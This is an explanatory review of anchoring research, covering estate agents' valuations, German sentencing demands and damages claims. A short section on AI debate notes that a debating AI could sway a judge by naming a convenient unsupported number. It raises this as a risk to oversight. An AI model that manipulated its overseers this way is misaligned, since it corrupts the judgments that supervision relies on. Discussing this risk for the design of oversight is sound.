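# Irrelevant numerical anchors and the judgments of experts, judges and professionals

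## What anchoring is and how it is measured

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just encountered, even when that number is irrelevant. Psychologists call the number an anchor and the shift the anchoring effect. They have found the effect in trivia answers, prices, probabilities and negotiations, but still disagree about what causes it. A volunteer who misjudges the height of a monument harms nobody, but estate agents, trial judges, doctors and auditors estimate numbers as part of their work, and their errors harm other people. It therefore matters whether professionals resist irrelevant anchors.

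### The wheel-of-fortune experiment

The best-known demonstration comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants estimated various percentages, including the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. For each question, the experimenter spun a rigged wheel of fortune in front of them, and it stopped at a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65.

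Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, a review of the early research, Chapman and Johnson (2000) counted four tests of incentives, including this one. Three found no reduction and one found a marginal reduction. Warning people about the anchor did not help either. So a fee or a wish to be right is unlikely to protect professionals much by itself, and any protection would have to come from what they know.

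Most later experiments copy the wheel's two-step procedure, in which participants answer a comparative question (higher or lower than the anchor?) and then give their estimate. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack explain how to run it in a classroom, which includes telling participants that a random device picked the anchors so that nobody takes them for hints. The comparative question makes people attend to the anchor, but the effect can occur without it. In one experiment that Mussweiler and colleagues describe, participants copied out five pages of either numbers between 4421 and 4579 or words. Those who had copied numbers later gave higher estimates of how many students at the University of Virginia would develop cancer. The exposure seems to have to be heavy, since Chapman and Johnson report that five pages of sums with large numbers raised a later estimate and a single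 page did not. These findings matter for professionals, who usually meet anchors somewhere in a file, without being asked a comparative question about them.

Tversky and Kahneman claimed that experienced researchers are prone to the same biases when they think intuitively. But their example was people with statistical training neglecting prior probabilities, not anchoring, so whether anchors also affect experts remained open.

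### Measuring the effect

Is a gap of 20 percentage points large? That depends on how far apart the anchors were. The usual yardstick is the anchoring index, which goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune in the 1974 experiment, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 = 0.36, so the estimates differed by a little over a third as much as the anchors did. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors.

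A second version of the index compares one anchor with no anchor. It divides the difference between the anchored and unanchored groups' medians by the difference between the anchor and the unanchored median. Suppose, for illustration, that people who never saw the wheel had a median estimate of 35. The index would be (45 − 35) / (65 − 35) = 0.33 for the high anchor and (25 − 35) / (10 − 35) = 0.40 for the low anchor. Calculating the index separately for each anchor shows whether one had a proportionally larger effect than the other, which the combined index cannot show.

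The index is sensitive to the choice of anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman dealt with this by asking a calibration group, who saw no anchors, to estimate each quantity, and then setting the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. More extreme anchors still have an effect (an anchor of 140 years raised estimates of Gandhi's age), but the index tends to shrink, because its denominator, the gap between the anchors, grows faster than the shift in estimates. When Chapman and Johnson had people price lotteries after seeing anchors of up to 28 times the lottery's expected value, the most extreme anchors had a smaller proportional effect. A low index from an experiment with very extreme anchors is therefore weak evidence that the participants resisted anchoring.

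Many studies report Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers scatter around their average. A d of 0.5 means that the anchor moved the average answer by half a standard deviation. If an anchor moves the average answers of professionals and novices by the same number of months or dollars, but the professionals agree more with one another, their d will be larger. Comparisons of experts and novices therefore need the raw shift as well as d.

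The size of the measured effect also depends on the experiment's design. Some experiments compare a high anchor with a low one, which captures the pull in both directions. Others compare an anchored group with a control group that saw no anchor, which captures the pull in only one direction. The first design should therefore produce larger effects. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues pooled the two kinds of legal experiment separately and found d = 0.91 without a control group and d = 0.58 with one.

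### Irrelevant and informative anchors

Moving an estimate towards a number is often sensible. Chapman and Johnson give the example of someone who has inherited an antique chair and estimates its value by starting from the price of a very similar one at a local dealer. That price is an informative anchor because it is evidence about the right answer. An irrelevant anchor, such as the number from the wheel of fortune, carries no information about the right answer. Anchors that the law forbids a decision-maker to use, such as a figure in inadmissible evidence, also count as irrelevant here, even though some of them are informative.

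Whether a shift toward an anchor is a mistake depends on how reliable the anchor is. Suppose a person's own knowledge points to a value m, with error variance s², and they then see a number a from a source with error variance t². If both errors are unbiased, independent and normally distributed, the best combined estimate is m + w(a − m), where w = s² / (s² + t²). Someone who follows this rule has an anchoring index of w. If the source is as reliable as the person's own knowledge, w is 0.5, and an index of 0.36 would mean moving too little. A wheel of fortune gives no information about the answer, so w is 0 and an index of 0.36 is entirely error.

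The same formula shows why comparisons between experts and novices can mislead. An expert's knowledge is more precise, so s² is smaller and so is the reasonable shift towards an informative anchor. Experts who move less than novices towards such an anchor may just be weighing evidence correctly, so their smaller shift is weak evidence that they would resist an irrelevant one. Experimenters therefore like anchors that nobody could mistake for evidence. *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) describes a study in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and then estimated the year Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their estimates were correlated with the phone numbers.

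Irrelevant anchors are harder to tell from informative ones outside the laboratory, and specialists disagree about particular cases. Chapman and Johnson hold that a house's listing price should be irrelevant to its appraised value, while Mussweiler and colleagues consider it clearly informative. The sum a plaintiff demands in a civil case is also hard to classify. A large demand might signal a serious injury, which would make a higher award reasonable, but Bystranowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which larger demands raised the damages without changing how severe participants thought the harm was.

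Irrelevant anchors seem to influence people less than relevant ones, but still more than they should. In *Age similarities in the anchoring effect in emotion intensity judgment*, participants rated the strength of emotions after high or low anchors. The gap between the high and low groups was about 15 points with relevant anchors and about 10 points with irrelevant ones.

### Rival explanations, and what they imply about experts

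Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move in the direction they think right, and stop too soon. In one version of this account, they stop when they reach the edge of the range they find plausible. A novice who finds anything from 20 to 50 per cent plausible would stop near 50 when coming down from 65, and near 20 when coming up from 10. An expert with a plausible range of 28 to 34 would stop at 34 or 28, so the gap would fall from 30 points to 6. Insufficient adjustment therefore predicts that real knowledge shrinks the effect without eliminating it. Lee and Morewedge (2021) separate the width of the plausible range from how far people correct within it, and expertise could narrow the range without reducing the under-correction.

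Jacowitz and Kahneman identified a difficulty with explaining anchoring as insufficient adjustment. By construction, 15 per cent of their calibration group had given estimates below the low anchor, yet many more than 15 per cent of the anchored participants said that the true value lay below it. The anchor had distorted the comparative answer before there was any estimate to adjust. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes that adjustments might fall short because people avoid those that feel extreme, while *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor.

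On the **numeric priming** account, the anchor is merely a number that is fresh in people's minds when they make an estimate. The effect of copying pages of numbers fits this well. Because the mechanism doesn't involve knowledge of the subject, experts should be about as vulnerable as anybody, unless they already know the answer. But the account also wrongly implies that any recent number will do. Anchors for the height of the Brandenburg Gate affect estimates of its height much more than estimates of its width, though both are in metres. Mussweiler and colleagues add that some effects last a week, which is hard to explain by brief priming when people see new numbers all day.

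Some anchoring may occur because people assume that a speaker who mentions a figure has a reason to, and so place their estimate near it. If that were the whole explanation, an expert would follow a well-informed colleague, discount a layperson and ignore a wheel of fortune. In *Blind or Biased?*, a review of anchoring in court, Englich (2006) accepts that people make such inferences in practice, since a prosecutor's legal training may suggest that the proposed sentence is about right. But these inferences cannot explain an effect that persists when participants believe the anchor is random, so Englich and her colleagues took care to make the randomness obvious to the lawyers they tested.

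**Selective accessibility** is the theory that has most influenced research with professionals. It holds that a person who considers whether the answer might equal the anchor calls up facts that fit it, and then bases the estimate on the facts that come to mind easily. Chapman and Johnson illustrate their similar version with a bus trip. Someone who has just seen a low price pictures hard plastic seats and diesel fumes, while someone who has seen a high price pictures reclining velour seats and a bar. Various tests support the theory. In one, people asked about a low temperature were quicker to recognise words such as "snow".

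On this account, an anchor should not affect an expert who already knows the value, because that person has no estimate to construct. A professional who has to work the value out from mixed evidence, as a trial judge does with a sentence, knows more relevant facts that the anchor could bring to mind, and so might be moved as much as a novice or even more. The effect should depend on how uncertain the particular judgment is, regardless of the person's years of service.

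**Scale distortion**, which Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012, holds that an anchor acts at the last step, when a person turns a judgment into a number. It changes what the numbers on the answer scale seem to mean, not what the person believes. After thinking about 34 months in prison, a trial judge might find that 12 months sounds short, and so need a larger number to express the same view of the crime. Experts who use a scale every day should have a steadier sense of what its numbers mean and so resist anchors better, but only on that scale. The anchor should not change how they rank cases by seriousness.

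*Anchoring without scale distortion* reports contrary evidence. Anchors still influenced estimates after twelve intervening questions about other values on the same scale, while the number people had considered immediately beforehand had little effect. Bystranowski and colleagues think that the evidence favours neither selective accessibility nor scale distortion, and that each may explain some cases. That seems fair, and it means we need experiments on professionals, not just theory, to determine whether expertise helps.

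### Debate between AI systems

The answer also matters for AI debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a debate judge, a person or another model that may know less than either of them, decides which answer to accept. The hope is that the debaters will expose each other's errors, so that the debate judge can reach sound decisions on matters too difficult to check alone. But the debaters also choose which numbers to mention. If a debate judge's estimates move towards any figure that comes up, a debater could shift the decision by naming a convenient one without any evidence for it. Appointing experts as debate judges would solve this problem only if expertise protects people from anchors.

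## Estate agents valuing a house with a manipulated asking price

Estate agents price houses for a living, so if practice protects people from anchors, it should protect an agent who has just walked round the house. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale published an experiment testing this in 1987. Later studies have used more professionals, random numbers and thousands of real sales, and their estimates of the effect's size differ widely.

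### The Tucson experiment

Plous, in *Anchoring and Adjustment*, describes a study in which Northcraft and Neale had dozens of estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, each visit one of two houses for sale. One had an official appraisal of $74,900 and the other of $135,000. The agents had twenty minutes to look round, and a ten-page packet with everything they would normally use to value a home except the appraisal. It included a summary sheet for the house, listings of other homes on sale in the neighbourhood, and details of nearby homes that had recently sold.

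All the agents who visited a house got the same packet, apart from the asking price. For some it was 11 to 12 per cent below the appraisal, for others 4 per cent below, 4 per cent above, or 11 to 12 per cent above. The anchor was therefore one line in a file, as it would be at work. Each agent then estimated the appraised value, a suitable price to advertise, a reasonable price for a buyer to pay, and the lowest offer they would accept if they were the seller. These are the agents' average answers for the $135,000 house:

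| Agents' estimate | Asking price $119,900 | Asking price $129,900 | Asking price $139,900 | Asking price $149,900 | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraised value | $114,204 | $126,772 | $125,041 | $128,754 | 0.49 |
| Price to advertise | $117,745 | $127,836 | $128,530 | $130,981 | 0.44 |
| Reasonable price to pay | $111,454 | $123,209 | $124,653 | $127,318 | 0.53 |
| Lowest acceptable offer | $111,136 | $122,254 | $121,884 | $123,818 | 0.42 |

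The index in the last column compares the highest and lowest asking prices, using averages because Plous gives no medians. For the appraised value it is (128,754 − 114,204) / (149,900 − 119,900) = 0.49, so the agents' average valuations differed by about half of the $30,000 difference in asking price. Results for the cheaper house were similar.

But nearly all of that shift comes from the agents who saw the lowest price. Between asking prices of $129,900 and $149,900, the average valuation rose by less than $2,000, an index of only 0.10. This pattern may be chance, because dozens of agents were spread over two houses and four prices, so each average is based on few people. Agents may also take a low price more seriously than one that looks too high, which they largely discount because sellers have an obvious motive to ask too much.

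Plous points out that the agents thought the asking price too high whatever it was. Even those who saw $119,900, well below the official appraisal, valued the house at less than that on average. An agent who had worked out the value independently would have found $119,900 cheap. The agents seem to have started from the asking price and taken something off, much as the theory of insufficient adjustment would predict. Yet when Northcraft and Neale asked them for their three main considerations, only one in ten mentioned the asking price.

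Northcraft and Neale also had students tour and value a house. Chapman and Johnson report that the students' valuations rose with the asking price, as the agents' did. Experience did not remove the effect, though it may have reduced it.

### Is an asking price evidence?

The main objection to the experiment is that an asking price is normally evidence of a house's value. The seller knows the house, and an agent has often advised on the price. If the agents in Tucson trusted the asking price as much as their own valuation, an index of 0.49 would be about right. The objection is stronger for two of the four questions. Buyers seldom need to pay more than the seller asks, so $111,454 is a sensible price for a house on offer at $119,900, even if it is worth $135,000.

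Northcraft and Neale's design partly answers the objection that an asking price is evidence of a house's value. The agents had inspected the house and had recent sales to compare it with, so the asking price should have added little. The objection also applies less to their appraisals, which are supposed to measure what the house is worth, not what the seller hopes to get. And agents who had deliberately used the asking price as evidence would probably have listed it among their considerations. But Plous allows that some may have been reluctant to admit relying on somebody else's price, and the agents had no reason to suspect that the price they were given was false. The experiment therefore shows that the asking price influenced their valuations, but not how much of that influence was a mistake.

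*The Effect of Anchoring Bias on the Estimation of Asking and Transaction Prices* (Węgrzyn and Kuta, 2024) describes an experiment by Scott and Lizieri (2012) that used an arbitrary anchor. In it, 139 students turned the last three digits of their phone numbers into a price in thousands of pounds, then valued four local houses. The number influenced their valuation of the first house, but the results for the other three were ambiguous. Scott's doctoral thesis, *An Analysis of Judgemental Bias in Housing Choice* (2011), reports that arbitrary anchors biased students' valuations even when he rewarded accuracy.

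Węgrzyn and Kuta used an anchor unrelated to prices. They gave students on real estate courses in Krakow the details of three similar flats and asked them to estimate the asking price and the eventual sale price of another. Some students first wrote down the last three digits of their phone number, with no suggestion that the digits were relevant to the flat. The two groups' estimates differed significantly, and Węgrzyn and Kuta put the potential difference at up to 10.5 per cent of the developer's asking price. That is a large difference for such a slight exposure, and with only 107 usable answers, the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

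All of these participants were students. The closest evidence on whether irrelevant anchors affect working valuers is historical. *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions* (Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Ünveren and Baycar (2019) of the 1875 property survey of Istanbul, in which appraisals of otherwise identical properties varied with their door numbers. A door number also indicates a property's position on the street, so the finding shows that an irrelevant number influenced official valuations only if the study adequately controlled for location.

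### Later experiments with property professionals

In *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited*, Black (1997) found that negotiators who were familiar with property often gave little weight to pricing information that was hard to process, and based their expectations on the asking price, the easiest number in the file to use. On this account, professionals rely on the seller's figure because they don't always apply what they know about valuing a house.

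Valuers may be more careful than estate agents. In *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates on Appraisal Judgment*, Diaz (1997) showed some appraisers an earlier valuation by an anonymous expert, which should be a better guide to a property's value than a seller's asking price. These appraisers' valuations differed from the others' in the direction anchoring predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Diaz had expected a strong effect and concluded that anchoring may be subtler than most people think.

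Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues (2019), in *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found a much larger effect. They had 90 estate agents and 90 students estimate the list price of a flat from a description and pictures. One group saw no price, another was told the owner was asking R$310,000 (Brazilian reais), and a third was told R$410,000. The anchoring index was 0.67 for the agents and 0.86 for the students.

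The agents did better, but both figures are probably inflated, because nobody had visited the flat and the participants guessed its list price after hearing the owner's asking price, which is nearly the same thing. An index of 0.67 would be reasonable for someone who thought the owner's price twice as reliable as their own guess, and 0.86 for someone who thought it about six times as reliable. Six times may be about right for a student with no idea what flats cost. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that the students followed the price deliberately and the agents unconsciously, but the index would be the same either way.

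In the most recent test, from Poland, Kazak and colleagues first asked five experts to value a flat from a short description. Their valuations averaged PLN 217,000 (Polish zloty), with a standard deviation of about PLN 13,000. The researchers then sent the same description to valuers, brokers, property managers and academics, adding a proposed price six standard deviations below or above that average (PLN 139,000 or PLN 295,000). The 90 people who saw the low price gave an average value of PLN 195,882, and the 80 who saw the high price gave PLN 267,508, which is an anchoring index of 0.46. Some very high answers, up to PLN 550,000, raised the second average, and the medians (PLN 190,000 and PLN 252,750) give an index of 0.40.

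These figures are close to the Tucson ones, but the two groups differed in makeup. Licensed valuers, who may price flats differently from brokers, made up 38 per cent of the low-anchor group and 54 per cent of the high-anchor group. The description also left out the flat's location, which most professionals would consider essential, so the proposed price was one of the few clues they had.

Kazak and colleagues' analysis can't really support their conclusion that years of experience made no difference. They correlated experience with the valuation error, which is positive when the estimate is too high and negative when it is too low. If experienced people ignored the anchors and beginners followed them, the beginners' errors would be positive after the high anchor and negative after the low one. These errors would roughly cancel out, so the correlation could be near zero even if experience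 had helped a great deal. The errors varied most among people with five years' experience or less, which would fit beginners following the anchors more closely, but would also fit beginners simply being worse at valuation.

Kazak and colleagues recommend training professionals to recognise anchoring and giving them several reference points instead of a single price, but neither is a sure remedy. Węgrzyn and Kuta cite a study by Palm and Andersson (2021) in which the effect persisted after real estate students had learned about it on a course. The asking price also influenced the agents in Tucson, even though they had a packet full of other reference points. Plous proposes a more active approach, imagining how the house would seem if its price had been surprisingly low.

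### Why the effect is so small in sales data

*A Homeowner's Dilemma* (Bucchianeri and Minson, 2013) analysed more than 14,000 sales, controlling for each home's features, location and date of sale. Higher starting prices went with higher sale prices, but for the average home, overpricing by 10 to 20 per cent was associated with only $117 to $163 more. On a $135,000 house, overpricing by 10 per cent adds $13,500 to the asking price, and $117 is less than 1 per cent of that. If raising an asking price raises valuations by half as much, sellers should gain far more than this from overpricing.

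The gap has several likely causes. The agents in Tucson gave opinions, whereas a sale needs a buyer who agrees to pay. A high asking price may sway the people who view a house but deter others from viewing it. Bucchianeri and Minson note that research on auctions predicts higher prices from low starting points, because bidders attract more bidders. Their figure of $117 to $163 is the net effect of such opposing forces, so individual buyers could be strongly anchored even if the sale price hardly moves.

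Buyers also see many homes, each with its own price, and have weeks to compare them, while an experiment gives people one asking price and a few minutes. Time does seem to matter when people spend their own money on housing. Węgrzyn and Kuta describe a study by Simonsohn and Loewenstein (2006), who found that people moving from expensive cities spent more on rent than people moving to the same city from cheaper ones, and then readjusted as they got used to local prices. (The movers may have differed in wealth in ways the data did not record.)

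The sales data also have weaknesses, because sellers choose their own asking prices. If the records omit a house's fine garden, the house will look overpriced and sell for more, which would exaggerate the effect of the asking price. Bucchianeri and Minson's further analyses suggest that neither hidden quality nor the sellers' motives explain their result. If hidden quality did play a part, the true effect would be even smaller. Sales records leave out homes that never sold, including any whose price drove every buyer away.

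The laboratory and market results are compatible because anchoring can badly distort one person's valuation while competition removes most of the error from the final price. That is reassuring for house buyers and sellers, but less so where one person decides the number, as in a mortgage appraisal or a court sentence. Even in the housing market, the effect was stronger in areas with more foreclosures and seriously late mortgage payments, perhaps because values there were harder to judge.

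### Prices that are too precise

Sellers also choose how precise to make an asking price. The New York Sun, in *Study: Precisely Priced Homes Sell for More*, reported that research on 27,000 home sales suggested a seller might do better asking $325,425 than $326,000. Manoj Thomas, a marketing professor at Cornell, attributed this to people associating precise numbers with cheap goods, which makes a price with no zeros at the end seem smaller. Węgrzyn and Kuta describe a bargaining experiment by Cardella and Seiler (2016) with 66 pairs of students, in which a high, precise asking price also led to the highest final price. This advantage tended to fade as the students gained negotiating experience.

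For amateurs, the more precise the price, the stronger the anchoring effect. For experts, precision also strengthens the effect, but only up to a point. With estate agents, a house price such as €978,781.63 can get the seller a worse result than a less exact figure. Earlier experiments had agents negotiate over houses, so it was unclear whether their knowledge of house prices or their general negotiating experience was responsible.

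*How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision in Price Decisions* reports a field experiment that separated the two. The researchers preregistered it, meaning that they fixed their plan before collecting the data. They recruited 400 professional estate agents and had them negotiate over either a house or a motor yacht, then measured what the agents were willing to pay, their counteroffers, and how competent they thought the other side was. If the backfiring depended on knowing the market, it should have happened with the house and not with the yacht. It happened with both, which suggests that general negotiating experience is enough. (Agents might still know more than most people about how sellers price expensive things.)

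The researchers attribute the effect of precise prices to how competent the seller seems to agents. A fairly precise price may suggest that the seller has researched the house's value, while one that runs to the cent looks foolish. They measured these impressions without manipulating them, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that overly precise prices backfire. If the explanation is right, agents' experience makes them suspicious of sellers who seem incompetent, but a wrong price that looks ordinary would not make them suspicious.

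## Prosecutors' demands and the sentences that follow

At the end of a German trial, the prosecutor asks for a particular punishment, and the defence lawyer then asks for a lighter one or an acquittal. The trial judge, who has to keep an accurate record of the trial, notes both of these sentencing demands and then chooses a sentence from the range the law allows. Only an appeal can correct that sentence.

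The choice of a sentence is often very uncertain. The psychologist Birte Englich and her colleagues worked with legal experts to write a rape case with everything a court would normally have, including statements by the victim, the defendant and witnesses, and reports by medical and psychological experts. Trial judges who read it together with the relevant law thought it realistic and complete, but Englich reports that their decisions ranged from acquittal to five and a half years in prison. The theory of selective accessibility predicts a strong anchoring effect when a judgment is this uncertain.

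### Demands of 12 and 34 months

Englich and Thomas Mussweiler (2001) gave participants files on the rape case that differed only in the prosecutor's demand, which was either 12 or 34 months. Mussweiler and colleagues describe a version with trial judges who had more than 15 years' experience on average. The judges considered whether the demand was too high or too low, then chose a sentence. Those who considered 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered 12. That is an anchoring index of just under 8 / (34 − 12) = 0.36, about the same as for the wheel of fortune. The samples were small, so the true figure could be a good deal higher or lower.

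A prosecutor's demand is normally an informative anchor, so an index of 0.36 could be reasonable. To remove this justification, Englich and Mussweiler told the trial judges that the demand came from a first-year computer science student playing the prosecutor. Such a student knows nothing about sentencing, so the judges had no good reason to move their sentences towards the demand.

Even so, the trial judges may have given the number some weight because they suspected that the researchers had chosen a sensible figure and attributed it to the student. Englich accepts a faint possibility that the effect depended on who made the demand, which is why her team went on to test openly random demands. Later work also suggests that the source matters. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, cite an experiment by Glöckner and Englich (2015) in which relevant demands had an effect but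 clearly irrelevant ones did not.

Another weakness is the comparative question, which asks participants whether the prosecutor's number is too high or too low. No court requires a trial judge to answer it before passing sentence. Someone who has just said that 12 months is too harsh would contradict themselves by imposing 30, and Imhoff and Nickolaus point to research suggesting that the wish to avoid such contradictions could explain anchoring by itself. They also note that in a 2005 experiment by Englich, in which a spectator shouted out a sentence, the effect could disappear when participants did not have to evaluate the number. The index of 0.36 may therefore overstate the effect of a demand that a trial judge merely hears.

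Englich and Mussweiler also found that the student's demand influenced inexperienced law students and experienced trial judges to a similar degree. Experience could still make some difference, because when sentences for the same case range over several years, small samples could easily hide a gap of two or three months between the groups. But the finding does show that 15 years on the bench doesn't make a trial judge immune.

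### Defence lawyers follow the prosecutor's number

Defence lawyers are supposed to counter the prosecutor's demand, so they might also counter its effect as an anchor. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested this in two parts, using the same rape case, in *The Last Word in Court* (2005).

In the first part, defence lawyers read the file, the relevant law and a prosecutor's demand of either 12 or 34 months, then wrote their own demand. Their demands ranged from acquittal to 30 months. Those who had seen the prosecutor ask for 34 months proposed higher sentences for their own client than those who had seen 12.

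The researchers then asked the lawyers what strategy they had followed. None said they had adapted to the prosecutor's demand. They said they had presented information to counter the prosecution, asked for the lowest possible sentence, tried to get probation, or demanded an acquittal. Englich concludes that the shift was an unwanted bias rather than a tactic.

Those answers could also come from more deliberate reasoning. The lowest possible sentence presumably means the lowest one the court might accept, and a lawyer might reasonably think that a court which has just heard 34 months will accept less leniency than one which has heard 12. A lawyer who reasoned this way would raise their demand without thinking of it as adapting to the prosecutor. People are also bad at reporting what influenced them, and few of the Tucson estate agents mentioned the asking price. Whether or not the lawyers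 knowingly followed the prosecutor's number, their demands did less to offset it.

In the second part, experienced trial judges and prosecutors took the role of trial judge. Each read the same file with the prosecutor's demand of 12 or 34 months and a defence demand that a lawyer in the first part had written after seeing the same number. This yoked design gave participants pairs of demands like those a real trial might produce, in which the defence had already reacted to the prosecution.

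The participants gave longer sentences after the higher prosecutor's demand. Their sentences ranged from six months on probation to 48 months in prison, so at least one participant went well above anything the prosecutor had asked for. The demand influenced participants with experience of criminal cases about as much as those without. The experienced participants were much more confident in their sentences, but confidence was unrelated to how much the demand influenced a participant. A trial judge's certainty is therefore a poor guide to whether a number has influenced the sentence.

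Englich, Mussweiler and Strack used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the prosecutor's influence came through the defence. This measures how far the link between the prosecutor's demand and the sentence weakens once the analysis also accounts for the defence's demand. If the link disappears, all of the influence came through the defence. They reported that the defence's demand partially mediated the effect. In her later review, Englich makes the stronger claim that the defence's demand accounted for most of the effect.

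If so, the prosecutor's demand influenced the trial judge through the defence lawyers' demands. But the experiment can't show how many months this added to the sentence, because it had no group of trial judges who saw the prosecutor's demand alongside defence demands that lawyers had written without knowing it.

### Does the first number win?

Englich argues that the order of speeches puts the defendant at a disadvantage. The law gives the defence the last word as a protection, but this means the judge hears the prosecutor's demand first. She describes two experiments with Viola Rost (2006) that reversed the order. In the rape case, trial judges who saw the same two demands gave lower sentences when the defence's came first. In a shoplifting case, the defence always asked for one month and the prosecutor for either three or nine. The prosecutor's demand influenced the sentence only when it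 came first.

Englich and Rost also varied the quality of the defence's arguments. Experienced trial judges rated a set of arguments, and participants then received either the three strongest or the three weakest. Participants could tell strong arguments from weak ones, but the quality made no difference to their sentences, while the prosecutor's number did. This is worrying if it holds, because rebuttal is supposed to work through arguments. However, Englich reports the direction of these results without sample sizes, and a small experiment can easily miss a real effect of good arguments.

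Imhoff and Nickolaus ran a much larger test of the order of demands. They recruited 507 students in criminal law lectures at several German universities, then excluded those from other disciplines and those who guessed that the study was about anchoring, which left 475. They preregistered the pattern of results that each theory predicted. Sentences should follow the first demand if the first number dominates, the second demand if the last number dominates, and the average of the two, in either order, if people combine them.

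The students took the role of trial judge in a manslaughter case. The defendant had made a surprise visit to his partner's town, seen her kissing another man in a bar and hit him over the head with a bottle, and the man had died. The students read police and medical reports, witness statements, both closing speeches and the relevant law, which allows a wide range of sentences. The researchers did not ask a comparative question. They printed the two demands on opposite sides of a sheet, so that nobody could see both at once. These are the average sentences, in months, with standard deviations in brackets:

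| Prosecutor's demand | Defence's demand | Average of the demands | Sentence, prosecutor first | Sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 90 | 89.5 (14.1) | 87.9 (21.1) |
| 153 | 75 | 114 | 102.9 (26.7) | 102.6 (26.3) |
| 153 | 27 | 90 | 84.7 (30.9) | 85.8 (28.4) |

Raising the prosecutor's demand from 105 to 153 months lengthened sentences by 13 to 15 months, an index of about 0.3. Lowering the defence's demand from 75 to 27 months shortened them by 17 to 18 months, an index of 0.35 to 0.38. The researchers' statistical model, which used all six groups, gives almost the same weights, with 0.29 for the prosecutor's demand and 0.37 for the defence's. If each sentence is a weighted average of the two demands and the student's own view of the case, the student's view counted for about a third.

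Speaking order made no detectable difference. Averaged over the three pairs of groups, sentences were 0.2 months longer when the prosecutor went first. Given the spread of the answers, the margin of error is about four and a half months either way, so a small advantage for the first speaker is still possible, but not one like that in the shoplifting experiment, which cancelled the effect of the other side's number.

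This experiment is better evidence than the reversed-order experiments because it was large and preregistered. But students are not trial judges, and people may think less carefully about hypothetical sentences than real ones. The students could also turn back to the first demand, which may have weakened any effect of order. Imhoff and Nickolaus reply that trial judges have both demands in their notes, so an effect that appears only when people cannot look back would not matter much in court.

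The more serious limitation is that the researchers wrote the defence's demands themselves. In *The Last Word in Court*, the prosecutor's advantage came largely from influencing the defence lawyers' demands, which could not happen in this experiment. Suppose that defence lawyers raise their demand by half a month for every month the prosecutor adds. Using the weights from the manslaughter case, each extra month in the prosecutor's demand would then add 0.29 + 0.5 × 0.37 ≈ 0.48 months to the sentence, compared with 0.29 if the defence's demand stayed the same. Speaking first would still help the prosecutor even though the trial judge treated both sides equally.

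Imhoff and Nickolaus doubt that experienced, well-prepared lawyers would shift in this way. The lawyers in the 2005 experiment did, but they had only just read the file when they saw the prosecutor's number. A real defence lawyer may have worked on the case for months and settled on a demand before the prosecutor speaks. None of these experiments tested lawyers who had prepared for that long, so the size of the prosecutor's advantage in real trials is uncertain.

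Having the defence speak first might not make trials fairer either. Englich acknowledges that judges would probably then move towards the defence's number, and that whether this is fairer is a question of values. The order of arguments may also have a separate effect. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments, contrasts the prosecutor's chance to anchor the court with a recency effect, in which people weighing ambiguous evidence are influenced most by the assessment they hear last. A defence lawyer who spoke first might therefore anchor the sentence but have less influence on how the court weighs the evidence.

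In the manslaughter experiment, the students' sentences varied more when the demands were further apart. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that each student followed one demand or the other, and that the averaging appeared only across the group. If so, widely separated demands make a defendant's sentence depend more on which trial judge hears the case.

But the scatter could also arise if everyone mixes the two demands but weights them differently. If some people give the prosecutor's demand 40 per cent of the weight and others 60 per cent, their sentences would differ by 6 months when the demands are 30 months apart and by about 25 months when they are 126 months apart. The sentences would spread out as they did, even though everyone had used both numbers. Under either explanation, the defence gains something by naming a number. Imhoff and Nickolaus suggest that a lawyer who asks only for an acquittal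 may lose the chance to offset the prosecutor's demand.

### Ignoring, attacking or countering a claimant's figure

Defence lawyers in American civil trials face a similar decision when the claimant's lawyer asks the jury for a large sum. They can ignore the figure, attack it as unreasonable, or propose a lower one as a counter-anchor. Many avoid proposing a figure because they fear it will sound like an admission of fault.

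Campbell and colleagues (2016) tested three defence responses to a damages demand on mock jurors, who saw a shortened medical malpractice trial. The claimant asked for either $250,000 or $5 million for pain, suffering and similar harms. The defence ignored the figure, called it outrageous, or said any damages should be no more than $50,000. Each juror decided alone, and the researchers combined the answers of twelve jurors at a time to simulate juries.

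The larger demand greatly increased the damages and slightly reduced the jurors' willingness to find the defendant liable. The first effect was much stronger, so asking for more still raised the average payment. For example, if a huge demand cut the chance of winning from 50 to 45 per cent but doubled the award, the average payment would rise by 80 per cent. Other researchers have argued that an absurd demand can backfire by destroying the claimant's credibility, but Bystranowski and colleagues cite Campbell and colleagues' experiment among those in which people's judgments moved towards even extremely high demands.

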